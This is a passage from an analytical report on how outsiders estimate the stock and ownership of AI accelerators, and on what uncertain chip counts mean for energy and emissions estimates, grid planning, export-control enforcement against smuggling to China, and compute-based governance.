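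Commercial analysts can have better sources than Epoch, including contacts in the supply chain, but outsiders can rarely check their work. When an analyst gives a total without the model behind it, outsiders can't tell which assumption went wrong. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. That total fits Amazon's later figure for Trainium2 only if about 1 million of the chips were older models, five times what SemiAnalysis's data implies. Epoch couldn't tell how Omdia had divided its total among chip types.

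Some analysts also confuse dies with packages. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) states that it counts Grace-Blackwell parts "by GPU dies, so one NVL72 rack equals 72 GPUs". This rule contradicts itself, because a rack has 72 packages but 144 dies. The 72 suggests that Air Street Press is counting packages. A reader who took "dies" literally and halved the count to get packages would end up with half the true number.

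Two sources that agree are not always independent, either. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic comparing vendors, lists 221,000 H100-equivalents for Amazon in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch estimates 335,000 Trainium2 chips for that quarter, each about 66% as fast as an H100, which gives the same total. The graphic therefore appears to repeat Epoch's estimate. Epoch in turn takes many of its prices and volumes from SemiAnalysis, so a mistake by SemiAnalysis could spread to several sources that seem independent.

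### Who owns the chips

To estimate ownership, outsiders have to divide an uncertain total among companies that mostly don't report their purchases. Nvidia says the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. Epoch then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

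After the spending check, Epoch raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue from about 11% to 13%. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending, which seemed wrong during an AI boom. The adjustment is sensible, but it rests on judgment. According to Voronoi's graphic, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so a difference of two percentage points would be about 59,000 H100-equivalents in that quarter.

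The analysts' estimates are also getting old. Most are from 2024 or early 2025. Epoch extended them through a year in which, by Epoch's estimate, Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024. Amazon and Google are especially hard to estimate because their capital spending also pays for their own chips and, in Amazon's case, for warehouses.

In April 2026 Epoch AI also found an accounting error in its ownership database. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", so it was counting some of them twice. This had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. The sales database was correct, and the two now agree. Two weeks later Epoch added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into China. Epoch publishes its corrections and code, so others can find such mistakes, whereas a commercial analyst could make the same error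 without its readers learning of it.

### How many chips are there in the world?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database launched. Epoch AI now estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. The chips Epoch AI leaves out, such as Microsoft's and Meta's own designs, probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

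The total is certainly much higher now, and 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents is a reasonable guess, though it is extrapolated from past growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Vendors sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Voronoi graphic. If sales then grew at that rate, the total reached about 42 million by the end of September 2026. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which would give about 49 million. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed, perhaps only because Nvidia was between chip generations.

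Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these chips are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that a chip starts work one quarter after its sale, so about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would have been running at the end of 2025. With a two-quarter delay, the number would be about 12 million. The five leading labs used about 6.1 million by Epoch's central estimates, which would be 38% of the running chips with the shorter delay and about half with the longer one. Epoch's conclusion that most AI compute is used outside these labs is therefore less certain than its estimate of the world total.

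Retirements are just as poorly documented but matter much less for now. Emberson's growth rate, applied backward from 20 million, implies that vendors had sold fewer than 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023. If their owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total would fall by only about 9%. The number of physical chips would fall by a larger share, because older chips are slower and more of them make up one H100-equivalent.

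Outsiders have only a rough idea of where the chips are. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a new Epoch database of chip imports. They report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%. These shares are probably accurate enough to show that the United States has several times as much compute as China. But a chip can move to another country after it is imported, and an estimate based on imports would then count it in the wrong country.

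## What does the missing data do to estimates of energy use?

Companies rarely publish how much electricity their AI chips use, so researchers usually estimate it from chip shipments. Any error in the number of chips carries over to the energy estimate. Companies also disclose little about how heavily the chips are used and where they are, and for some purposes those gaps matter more than the missing chip counts.

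### From chips to electricity

The calculation multiplies six numbers:

electricity = chips running × rated power × server overhead × building overhead × average load × hours

Rated power is the most electricity a chip can draw for a sustained period. Server overhead covers the CPUs, fans and networking around the chips. Building overhead is mostly cooling, and operators state it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Average load is the equipment's average draw over the year as a share of its maximum.

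Suppose a company runs a million chips rated at 1,000 watts each, or 1 gigawatt. Multiplying by 1.4 for server overhead and 1.2 for data center overhead (PUE) gives 1.68 gigawatts. Running at full load all year would use 14.7 terawatt-hours (TWh), compared with 8.8 TWh at an average load of 60%.

The overheads in this example may be a little low. Epoch AI says that an AI data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which would raise the full-load figure to 17.5 TWh. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a site with 100,000 H100s needs about 131 megawatts, including a small safety margin. That is about 1,310 watts per chip, or 1.9 times Nvidia's 700-watt rating.

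| Factor | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| Chips running | Occasional totals, mostly for chips shipped |
| Rated power | Nvidia publishes it; analysts estimate it for many other chips |
| Server overhead | Nvidia's server specifications and a few measurements by researchers |
| PUE | Averages from the largest cloud companies |
| Average load | Almost nothing |

Uncertainty about power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, probably causes little of the error. PUE is about 1.1 to 1.2 at the best large data centers and 1.5 to 1.7 at older sites, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026). Most new AI data centers should be near the low end.

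Average load is much less certain. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government lab, published a new edition of its national estimate in June 2026. In it, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, calculate a server's average power like this:

average power = busy power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Utilization is the computing a server does in a year as a share of the most it could do. For 2030, the lab assumes 80% for training servers but only 20% for inference servers, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. It also assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy server draws 80% of its rated power, training servers average 68% and inference servers 32%. The million chips in the example would then use 10 TWh a year for training or 4.7 TWh for inference.

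These assumptions come largely from conversations with people in the industry. The lab's previous edition, in 2024, put inference utilization at 40%. Some experts told the lab that idle power could be as high as 50% of rated power, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed the 20% figure, but did not confirm that it still holds once customers run the servers themselves.

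### Where the main studies get their chip counts

Berkeley Lab buys its main chip counts from the market research company IDC and compares them with Omdia's. Like other outsiders, IDC works from revenue, prices and supply-chain data, so the uncertainties in its counts carry over to the lab's energy estimate. The lab calculates the installed base by adding up each year's shipments and removing servers after an assumed life, which is five years for those with accelerators.

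IDC counted just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024, of which 73%, about 5.1 million, were GPUs. Smith and colleagues write that H100s and H200s dominated the mix. But Jensen Huang put Nvidia's shipments of the whole Hopper generation, which includes both chips, at 4 million outside China through October 2025. IDC must therefore be including many other GPUs or overcounting. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because IDC charges for the data. For custom chips such as TPUs, IDC has only a worldwide total, and the lab's central estimate assigns all of them to the United States.

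US data centers used an estimated 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The estimate for 2023 differs between editions. The 2024 edition estimated 176 TWh, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The new edition's growth rate implies about 168 TWh, mainly because its data show fewer GPU shipments and its assumptions about inference are lower.

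The IEA also starts from Omdia's figures for server shipments. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* shows that AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh of the 2025 total, or about 0.5% of the world's electricity.

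Two studies with similar methods can still produce very different estimates. In its 2025 edition, the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, and Berkeley Lab's new figure is 51% higher. Smith and colleagues think the gap shows how much such forecasts depend on assumptions about shipments.

Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, has estimated AI's energy use in two ways. The first estimate, in 2023, started from a projection that Nvidia would ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. At full capacity, those servers would use at least 85.4 TWh a year, according to Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*. The second, in *Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications* (2025), started from TSMC's packaging capacity, because analysts broadly agree on that figure. The result was 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts,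 or 46 to 82 TWh over a year, as quoted in FlowingData's *AI energy usage rough estimates for the hardware* (2025).

That range covers only hardware produced in 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't contradict the IEA's 155 TWh for 2025. De Vries-Gao later used a figure of 23 gigawatts for AI in 2025, according to Slashdot's *AI's Water and Electricity Use Soars In 2025*. AI would have used about 200 TWh if it had drawn 23 gigawatts all year, but less, and possibly closer to the IEA's estimate, if it reached that level only toward the end.

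### What meters and construction plans add

A utility can measure each data center's energy use by reading its meter, without counting chips. But the public seldom sees the readings, and a meter for the whole building can't separate energy used for AI from energy used for other computing.

Company totals have the same limitation. The IEA calculated that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, though it had to infer Amazon's share from figures on water. That is about a quarter of the 415 TWh it estimates for all data centers that year, so most of the world total comes from operators that this sum doesn't cover. De Vries-Gao points out in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that operators' environmental reports don't distinguish AI from other workloads.

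The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, bases its estimate on construction. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that EPRI takes existing and announced US data centers and makes assumptions about how many will be finished and how heavily their owners will use them. Its range for 2030 is roughly 390 to 800 TWh. The top is about twice the bottom, compared with 1.6 times for Berkeley Lab, so starting from construction hasn't produced a narrower range. The two ranges do overlap a lot, which is mildly reassuring.

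To convert capacity into electricity use, analysts also have to guess how much of that capacity data centers use on average. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh averages 74 gigawatts over a year. Data centers seem to use only about half the grid capacity they ask for, because they need backup equipment and room for maintenance, so the lab estimates that they will need connections for 148 gigawatts. An analyst who started from 148 gigawatts and assumed 60% use instead of 50% would get 778 TWh.

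### Chips, load or location?

Berkeley Lab tested its 2030 estimate by changing a few assumptions at a time.

| Assumption for 2030 | US data centers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −11% |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| Accelerators last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh | −9% |
| Idle power and inference utilization of 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +21% |

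Load has the largest effect here partly because the lab tested only a small error in the number of chips. Each 1% change in the number of accelerators changes the total by nearly 5 TWh, so a 28% error in shipments would affect the total as much as the change in load does. An error of that size is quite possible in a forecast. Since the 2024 edition, analysts have cut their projections of 2030 shipments by as much as half.

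However, that cut hardly changed the energy forecast. The 2024 edition projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*, and the new central estimate for that year is 464 TWh, near the middle of that range. Analysts now expect fewer chips, but larger ones that use more power. A chip count is therefore of little use for estimating energy use unless the chip models are also known.

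For past years, uncertainty about load probably causes more error in energy estimates than uncertainty about the number of chips. Judging by Huang's totals, outsiders can count Nvidia's GPUs to within about 15% for each generation, but the same chips can use twice as much electricity for training as for inference. For a single company, the error in the chip count can be just as large, as the mistaken Trainium2 estimate showed.

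The location of chips hardly affects estimates of the world's total electricity use, but it is the main source of uncertainty in estimates of emissions. Coignion and colleagues estimated that AI video services would use 724 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. The top of their range for electricity was 2.4 times the bottom, but for emissions it was 17 times. The carbon intensity of the local grid contributed 12 times as much to the spread in emissions as the number of videos did.

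How much each gap matters also depends on what the estimate is for. In Berkeley Lab's high-load case, data centers use 21% more electricity but need no more grid capacity, because the equipment is the same. A planner sizing a power line mostly needs the number of chips and their rated power, while someone calculating emissions needs the average load and the location.

### Grid planners and duplicate requests

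A developer planning one data center may apply for power in several places and build wherever it gets a connection first. If it applies in three places for the same 500-megawatt campus, planners see 1.5 gigawatts of demand. Secrecy about early projects makes these duplicates harder to spot, because one utility may not know that the developer has also applied to another.

The queue for power in Texas far exceeds the state's record demand of 85 gigawatts. The IEA reports that large customers, about three-quarters of them data centers, had asked the state's main grid operator for 63 gigawatts by December 2024, 130 gigawatts four months later, and over 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of such projects to go ahead, but it does not say how many are duplicates.

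Data on chip supply can at least show that the Texas queue is inflated. According to the IEA, analysts estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. If data centers still made up three-quarters of the queue in January, their requests totaled about 170 gigawatts, or about seven years of the world's maximum output. Allowing for cooling and for connections twice as large as the average draw reduces this to nearly three years of output, still for a single state. The comparison is rough because data centers also hold ordinary servers.

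Supply data can't show which power requests are duplicates. A list of each company's current chips wouldn't show this either, because developers apply for power years before the chips arrive. Some grid operators now ask for larger deposits and set tighter deadlines, which should discourage speculative requests without the need to count chips.

Other places have similar problems. In Alberta, Canada, requests to connect data centers totaled 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new data-center connections to 1.2 gigawatts. In the UK, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

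### Local communities and climate accounts

National averages don't show how data centers affect the places around them. Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but as much as 20% to 30% of the electricity in some of the regions where they cluster. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) reports that 19 of the 21 large AI sites under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

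If a utility builds for demand that never arrives, its other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment. Their bills can also rise if the demand does arrive. Newkirk and colleagues cite a Virginia legislative report that found data-center growth could add $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs. The IEA argues that prices don't have to rise, because a large, steady customer can spread the cost of existing power plants and lines over more electricity. Whether prices rise depends on how much spare capacity an area has, how regulators divide the costs, and whether the utility's forecast was right.

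Missing data also affects companies' estimates of the emissions from their own use of AI. For a company that spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if the company calculates from spending, but 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes if it has energy data from the provider. Training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint. The share depends on how much work the model does over its lifetime, and no frontier developer discloses that amount.

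Dodds reported in *The Independent* that De Vries-Gao put global emissions from AI's electricity use in 2025 at 33 million to 80 million tonnes. De Vries-Gao blamed the uncertainty on the companies' lack of transparency.

### Do per-query figures tell more?

AI companies have been more willing to publish how much energy a single query uses than how much they use in total. Google says the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI gives an average of 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT. Google also reports that energy per prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Some argue that if efficiency improves that quickly, chip counts are a poor guide to AI's energy use.

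The companies have reason to question outside estimates. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites work finding that researchers who measure AI models on test equipment can overstate the energy of a query by a factor of 4 to 20, because they miss the savings from serving many users at once. Efficiency has also offset growth before. US data centers did far more computing over the 2010s but used about the same amount of electricity throughout.

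But AI queries account for very little of the electricity data centers use. The IEA calculated that 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of data centers' total use.

In mid-2025 ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts would use 0.31 TWh over a year. OpenAI's reported computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts and ran at 60% load, OpenAI used about 6.6 TWh that year, roughly 20 times as much as the prompts would. The rest presumably went to training, research, video and other services, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown.

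A median may also fail to reflect the heaviest uses. The IEA estimates that an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, can use about 50 watt-hours per task, counting only the GPUs. If 95 of 100 requests use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other five use 50 each, the median is 0.24 but the average is 2.7, about 11 times the median. Idle equipment, cooling and training also use energy. Coignion and colleagues found that these raised the total for an AI video to about 100 watt-hours, 4.1 times the GPU energy used to generate it.

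So far, AI use has grown faster than efficiency. The IEA says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the tasks had stayed the same, companies would have run at least 15 times as many of them, but they also moved to tasks that use more energy.

Coignion and colleagues calculate that AI video's emissions would stay flat until 2030 only if the energy needed for the same output fell by about 75% a year, which they consider impossible through software improvements alone. They may be too pessimistic, since Google cut the energy used per text prompt by 97% in one year. But that is weak evidence that video services could sustain 75% cuts for four years.

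## What does the missing data do to compute governance?

A 5% error in the number of the world's chips would barely change an energy forecast, but it could matter a great deal for governance. Five percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 was about a million H100-equivalents, enough to train a very large model in days. How much the missing data matters depends on the government's task, since each task needs a different count.

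| Task | Count it needs |
|---|---|
| Enforcing export controls | The identity and location of each restricted chip |
| Checking a reported training run | The chip-hours one developer spent on one model |
| Capping or slowing AI development | All capable chips, including those nobody has declared |

Epoch AI's public totals provide none of these.

### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

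The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the main estimates of how many are smuggled in anyway. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the 2024 number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, a real cloud company outside China buys large batches from server makers and passes some of them on. CNAS based its inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, on known cases where possible.

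Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute. Epoch estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of gray-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors.

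| Epoch's method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch averaged random draws from the two methods, which shrinks the spread and puts the lower end of the combined range above that of either method. This is justified only if the methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely on press investigations, and several cases appear in both. Agreement with other estimates is also limited reassurance. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch's model of the vendors also follows CNAS.

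Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators and journalists find. Epoch's median assumption is 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, each chip found represents four smuggled chips. At 10% it would represent ten, and at 80% only 1.25. Epoch concedes that it can't tell from the evidence which rate is right.

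The answer affects whether the export controls look like a success. Epoch's figures imply that China got roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of its AI compute at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally allow.

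Better sales totals from Nvidia would do little to narrow the range of smuggling estimates. Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's shipments outside China was about 0.8 million H100-equivalents below Jensen Huang's figure, a gap larger than Epoch's estimate of all smuggled chips. An analyst who subtracted known fleets from known shipments therefore couldn't tell smuggled chips from error. Even with an exact sales total, fleet sizes would be too uncertain for the subtraction to work. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, calls diversion "indisputable" but its exact volume unknown.

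### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for 89% of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. One concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others with diverting servers to China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a pass-through company, but explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a broker has admitted breaking the export rules, but Liaw denies the charges.

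The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia's own inspections had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could be in storage. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had since found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but it didn't give a number.

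Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says US and Malaysian officials and Nvidia all inspected its sites and found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said it investigated and debunked the claims in 2025, and China's embassy calls the allegations groundless smears.

The US government has taken a different view. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025, and sent agents to Megaspeed the next month, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

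On December 8 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment accusing Shuwei "Sam" Shao of conspiring with Liaw and others (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or Huang, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

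The indictment also means that Epoch's estimate may have counted some chips twice, because it treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate. If all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs were among the servers in the Super Micro case, Epoch counted about 111,000 H100-equivalents twice, and correcting this would lower its total from 282,000 to 171,000. The overlap is probably smaller, since earlier reporting suggested Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres.

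Even Nvidia seems to have had trouble counting Megaspeed's chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. These may or may not be the 50,000 chips that were missing from the inventory. Of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited, two said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

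Malaysian trade records also show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia says it had banned all sales to the company five months earlier. The implied price of about $45,000 per chip is within Epoch's range for that model, so the records are at least plausible.

Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, told senators that diverted chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". The case of a server containing banned Nvidia chips that turned up in Shanghai fits that account. Its maker, Gigabyte, says it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte's sales record could be accurate and still not show where the chips ended up.

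Other cases continue to appear. In October 2026 US agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent servers to China through third countries, using false paperwork. In November Singapore charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight GPUs, the total would be about 7,300 GPUs.

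### Checking a developer's arithmetic

Some laws apply to an AI model only if training it took more than a certain amount of computing. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer does the calculation, so a regulator may want a way to check it.

The size of a fleet can show that a company is too small to have crossed the threshold. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, as in the earlier training example, would need a full year to perform 10^26 operations, so a regulator could safely ignore a company with only 2,000. This test doesn't help with a large lab, because a million H100s could perform more than 120 training runs of that size in a year.

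For large labs, a regulator would need to know how many chips the developer used for a particular model and for how long. Suppose a developer reports that it used 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. At 40% of peak speed, that is the work of about 26,000 H100s for 100 days. If the cloud company's records show that the developer used 40,000 H100s for 100 days, those chips could have performed 1.4 × 10^26 operations at the same speed. The developer might have underreported its operations, or its chips might have run at only 26% of their peak. Training with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's peak speed, would add uncertainty. The regulator could use the records to decide what to ask, but it would need the developer's technical logs to get the answers.

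This check works better for labs that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because cloud companies have their own reasons to keep accurate billing records. A lab could still split a training run among several cloud companies, so the regulator would need records from all of them. Google trains its models on its own chips, so no outside company has a second set of records.

### Chips that nobody declared

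An agreement to slow or cap AI development needs a complete baseline count of the chips that exist when it begins, because any chips missing from that count can stay undeclared afterward.

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, and each declares its data centers so that the other can inspect them. One side keeps a million H100s off its list. At 40% of a peak near 10^15 operations per second, those chips could break the limit very quickly:

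10^26 ÷ (10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

Inspectors who came once a month could easily miss such a training run. A higher limit would give them more time to notice one, since a run of 10^28 operations would keep the same chips busy for 290 days.

Hiding a million H100s would be hard because they would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power, based on Newkirk and colleagues' figures. The owner could spread them over 50 sites of 26 megawatts each, but training would slow down because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. Satellite images and electricity records could therefore limit how much one side could hide. They would be less useful for detecting 50,000 hidden chips, which could still perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

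Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Tests by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that it had done so several times, so its declaration was probably incomplete, but inspectors could not establish how much more it had. Chip inspectors would have an advantage because TSMC packages most accelerators and could supply a record of what it has produced. The record would show how many chips to look for but not who has them now.

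Counting new chips is much easier than counting existing ones, since inspectors could start at the packaging plants. As long as the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the older chips quickly become less important. If 5% of today's computing power were unaccounted for, it would be only 1.5% of the total in a year and 0.5% in two years. But if an agreement stopped the stock from growing, the uncounted chips would stay just as important until they wore out. Governments that might want such an agreement later therefore have a reason to start keeping records now.

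Smuggled chips make the baseline harder to establish. The low and high ends of Epoch's estimate for China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the hidden fleet in the example. China's government may not know the number either. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, but owners who declared them would give the United States evidence against their suppliers. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty to get an honest count.

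### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several people in the AI industry called for some control over the pace of development. As reported, none of the main proposals would have labs disclose how many chips they have.

- In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.
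- In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.
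- On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

A chip count would do little to enforce Amodei's waiting period, because a regulator would have to know what the chips were doing, and evaluators inside the lab are better placed to find out. It would be more useful for blocking risky training, because a government can stop a run only if it knows about it in time. Fleet data would show which labs could finish a large run within days and so would have to give advance notice.

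A lab can measure perplexity only for the models it chooses to test, so a good score for one model doesn't show that the lab has no others. Records of chip use could show whether it had enough unexplained computing time to train another. Kaplan's worry about gaming strengthens the case for this check, since a lab would find it harder to fake a cloud company's records than its own test results.

### Could regulators simply ask?

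Missing public data might do little harm to domestic regulation, because a government can demand information that companies don't publish. The Commerce Department did this when it asked Nvidia for information on its sales to Megaspeed. Similarly, a regulator that wants to check a training run can ask the developer and its cloud company for their records.

The Megaspeed case shows the limits of this argument. If Bloomberg is right, officials asked for a count and got one that was 50,000 too low, and journalists found the mistake using outside evidence. Regulators may also lack the staff to check what they receive. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the agency that enforces the export rules had about $55 million a year to do so. Public data lets others do some of the checking and also monitor the government. Treasury Secretary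 Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

Congress may give officials more data on chips. CNAS recommended in 2025 that companies notify the government whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership abroad. The annual defense bill that House Republicans released on December 8, 2026 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

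None of this solves the problem for an international agreement, because neither China nor the United States can order the other's companies, such as Huawei, Nvidia and Google, to disclose their chip shipments and fleets. Each government would know only what the agreement required the other to reveal about its chips, plus whatever spies and outside analysts could find.

### Is hardware worth counting?

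Some critics think compute is the wrong thing for regulators to count. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers keep finding ways to make smaller models more capable.

The evidence supports part of this criticism. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a result that takes 8,000 H100s running for a year today would take 800 a little over two years from now. A threshold that covers only the largest labs today would then miss many smaller companies with models as capable as those labs have now, and the number of hidden chips that an agreement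 could tolerate would keep shrinking. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold may not count that computing.

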